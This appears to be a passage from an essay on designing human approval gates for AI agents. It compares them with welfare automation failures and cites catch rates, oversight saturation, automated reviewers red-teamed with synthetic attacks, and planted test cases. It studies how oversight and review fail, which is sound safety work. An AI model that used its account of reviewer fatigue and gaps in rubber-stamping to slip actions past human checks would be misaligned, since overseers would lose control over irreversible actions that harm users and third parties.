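Greater expertise can't explain it either, since the people from outside the industry did better. The wording is a likely cause, since a shell command takes more knowledge to judge than a sentence in plain language. The invoice experiment supports this explanation, because volunteers stopped far more forbidden requests when the display made the consequences clear.

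Two other differences probably contributed. People who see overreach in more than a third of prompts soon learn to expect it, and people in the middle of a coding task are thinking about other things. No experiment has separated these causes.

An organisation shouldn't plan around either number, because a 60% catch rate is probably too optimistic for a gate where errors are rare, and 14% may be too pessimistic for readable prompts that reach someone with time to answer them. The 39% from the hidden-fault experiment falls between the two, even though its participants could take as long as they liked and run their own tests.

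### Lawful decisions and correct ones

Courts may uphold a decision that a re-check would reverse, because they don't ask whether the result was right. Conversely, Australia's cancellations were all unlawful, but some people would presumably have lost their payments under a lawful process too. A benefits office therefore has to pass both the legal test and the re-check, and a court victory is weak evidence of its catch rate. For an agent that deletes a programmer's temporary files, usually only the catch rate matters.

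The findings about officials also appear to conflict, since screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong risk scores while Polish counsellors hardly ever changed a result. Part of the conflict comes from the measurements, because nobody knows how many of the Polish results were wrong. The rest fits the conditions in the table, as the screeners had facts that didn't come from the model and the counsellors had very little time.

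Allegheny County's screeners resisted bad scores even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. This suggests that giving reviewers independent facts matters more than making refusal easy, though the evidence comes from only one county.

### How far the comparison with welfare holds

Agents differ from welfare systems in ways that change how some of the conditions apply.

AI agents act much faster than welfare systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which people can no longer keep up, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. Welfare agencies reach that point too, but they can slow down or hire more staff. A programmer running several agents can't hire a team of reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that safety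 is highest when only some of the actions reach that person. This result comes from a model rather than an experiment with people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites more direct support, a 2025 result in which selecting cases for human review caught about 15% more of the real problems than reviewing everything, with false alarms held at 1%. Reviewers therefore still need time, but asking them to approve every action is a bad way to provide it.

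An agent's user is often the person harmed by a bad action, unlike a welfare official, who never loses the benefit they stop. A programmer who might lose their own work has a good reason to read the prompt and doesn't need a hearing to tell their side. But according to Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy generally reported more approvals without close review, not fewer. The user also wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, which is impractical for someone working alone. If the action would delete a colleague's branch or change a customer's record, though, the welfare lessons apply in full, and the colleague or someone acting for the customer should have a say.

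Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built by the company's customers and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones, and a person who spent ten minutes reviewing each would need 80 minutes. This is a strong argument for letting most actions proceed without approval and saving human attention for the few that can't be reversed.

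The estimate relies on an AI model that classified actions one at a time, so it can miss steps that look harmless individually but together leak confidential data. Whether an action is reversible also depends on who is affected. An office can restore a stopped payment a month later, but that doesn't undo an eviction in the meantime. Approvers therefore most need a real choice and the power to refuse when the person affected can't get back what they lost.

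Finally, no appeal body reviews what agents do. In the Robodebt case, tribunal members explained in writing what was wrong with the scheme, though appeals had limited effect: few people appealed in Michigan, and Australia's welfare department kept averaging incomes after losing appeals. Nobody outside a software team normally collects complaints about deleted branches, so the team has to find any pattern in its own records. Records therefore matter more for agents than for welfare, but keeping them is the condition that developers seem to meet least.

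### Is a failed human gate a reason to automate review?

Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. It also doesn't get tired, and its developers can attack it repeatedly and fix what they find. Anthropic reports that when the AI safety company Apollo Research did this with synthetic attacks, the reviewer's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. A better-designed gate might improve the human score but may not close the gap, since people in the invoice experiment still approved 24% of forbidden requests with the best display. For common coding actions that are easy to undo, automated review looks like the better default.

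The argument doesn't apply to benefits. Robodebt's flaw was its rule, and a second program that followed the same rule would have approved every debt. The law may also require a person to exercise discretion, however accurate the software is. Mitchell and colleagues answer the stronger argument, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, by pointing out that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability. A benefits office can use software to catch more errors, as long as the software can't stop anyone's payment.

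### A gate for 1,000 proposals a day

Suppose an agent at a benefits office compares records and proposes stopping 1,000 payments a day. Two officers working seven hours each would have about 50 seconds a case, which is long enough to read a summary and click but not to telephone anyone. At ten minutes a case, they could decide 84 a day. The ten-minute figure is a judgement, close to what successful reviewers needed in the hidden-fault experiment, and the office would have to test it on its own cases.

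Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that officers catch 10% of errors in 50 seconds and 80% in ten minutes. If the 84 cases are a random selection, the results are:

| Arrangement | People who wrongly lose a payment each day |
|---|---|
| Officers spend 50 seconds on every case | 90 |
| Officers spend ten minutes on 84 cases, and the other payments stop automatically | 93 |
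| Officers spend ten minutes on 84 cases, and the other payments continue | 2 |

The catch rates are invented, but the comparison shows that careful review achieves almost nothing if the remaining cases go through by default. The most important design decision is therefore to continue a payment until an officer decides to stop it.

This costs money, because about 824 correct proposals would wait each day. If the overpayments average £100 a week, delaying those cases by a week costs about £82,000. Twenty extra officers would cost far less for a day, so an office that trusts its agent should be able to justify hiring them.

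Before an officer sees a case, the agent checks payroll and other records and withdraws its proposal if they support the claim. Otherwise it writes to the claimant to explain the problem and allows a month for a reply. These steps can clear claimants but can't stop payments. In Britain's expanded child benefit scheme, a payroll check and later enquiries cleared about 60% of the families. At that rate, 400 of the 1,000 cases would still need a decision, requiring ten officers. If the steps removed only the 100 wrong proposals, the remaining 900 would require 22 officers.

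The agent may send two officers at most 80 cases a day, which leaves time for four tests but none for breaks. If the officers fall behind, the agent has to stop opening cases, or the office will build up a queue like Michigan's. Most of the 80 should be the largest apparent overpayments. Perhaps eight should be drawn at random from all claims, so that the office can find out whether the agent's choices are better than chance and officers can't assume that every file is suspicious.

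A separate program collects the original records, so the agent doesn't control what the officer sees. The officer sees each figure with its source and date, the claimant's reply in their own words and the legal question to be decided, but no risk score. The officer records a provisional answer before seeing the agent's argument, then chooses to continue the payment, stop it or ask for more information. Every choice requires an equally short explanation, so disagreeing with the agent takes no more work than agreeing. Neither the officers nor their manager should have a savings target.

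They can also report a faulty rule to someone with the authority to pause all cases that depend on it, an option Robodebt's staff lacked.

The agent can never stop or reduce a payment, find that someone was dishonest, or decide whether hardship outweighs a rule. It also can't treat silence as an admission, so if a claimant hasn't replied, an officer phones them. The office should enforce these limits through access rights, so that the payment system accepts a stop only from an officer's account. Instructing the agent not to stop payments would be much weaker.

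To measure how well the gate works, staff outside the team add four test cases a day. They use old files that they have altered so that stopping the payment would be wrong. For example, the payroll record might belong to someone with a similar name, or the agent might have spread a summer's wages over the whole year. The officers don't know which cases are tests, and no real payment depends on the tests.

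After 20 working days there are 80 results. If the officers refused 64, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 87%. This interval is narrow enough to distinguish a working gate from rubber-stamping. For one officer with 40 tests and the same catch rate, the interval is about 65% to 90%, which is too wide to rank two competent officers after a month.

Officers should learn soon after each test whether they missed it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% after seeing their results, though practice may have helped too. The effect of a reminder may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they support running a few tests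 every day rather than one large test a year.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining, and warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. An officer could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and would have a reason to do so if the office used the scores to set pay. A colleague should therefore also re-check a sample of refusals.

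Planted cases contain only the mistakes somebody thought of. The Australian quality checks passed unlawful cancellations because the people using them believed the procedure was lawful. Each month, someone from outside the office should therefore decide a random sample of stopped payments afresh, calling each claimant as part of the review. A lawyer should also look for outcomes that the law allows but that never occur, because their absence can reveal a serious fault in the gate even if the officers catch every planted error.
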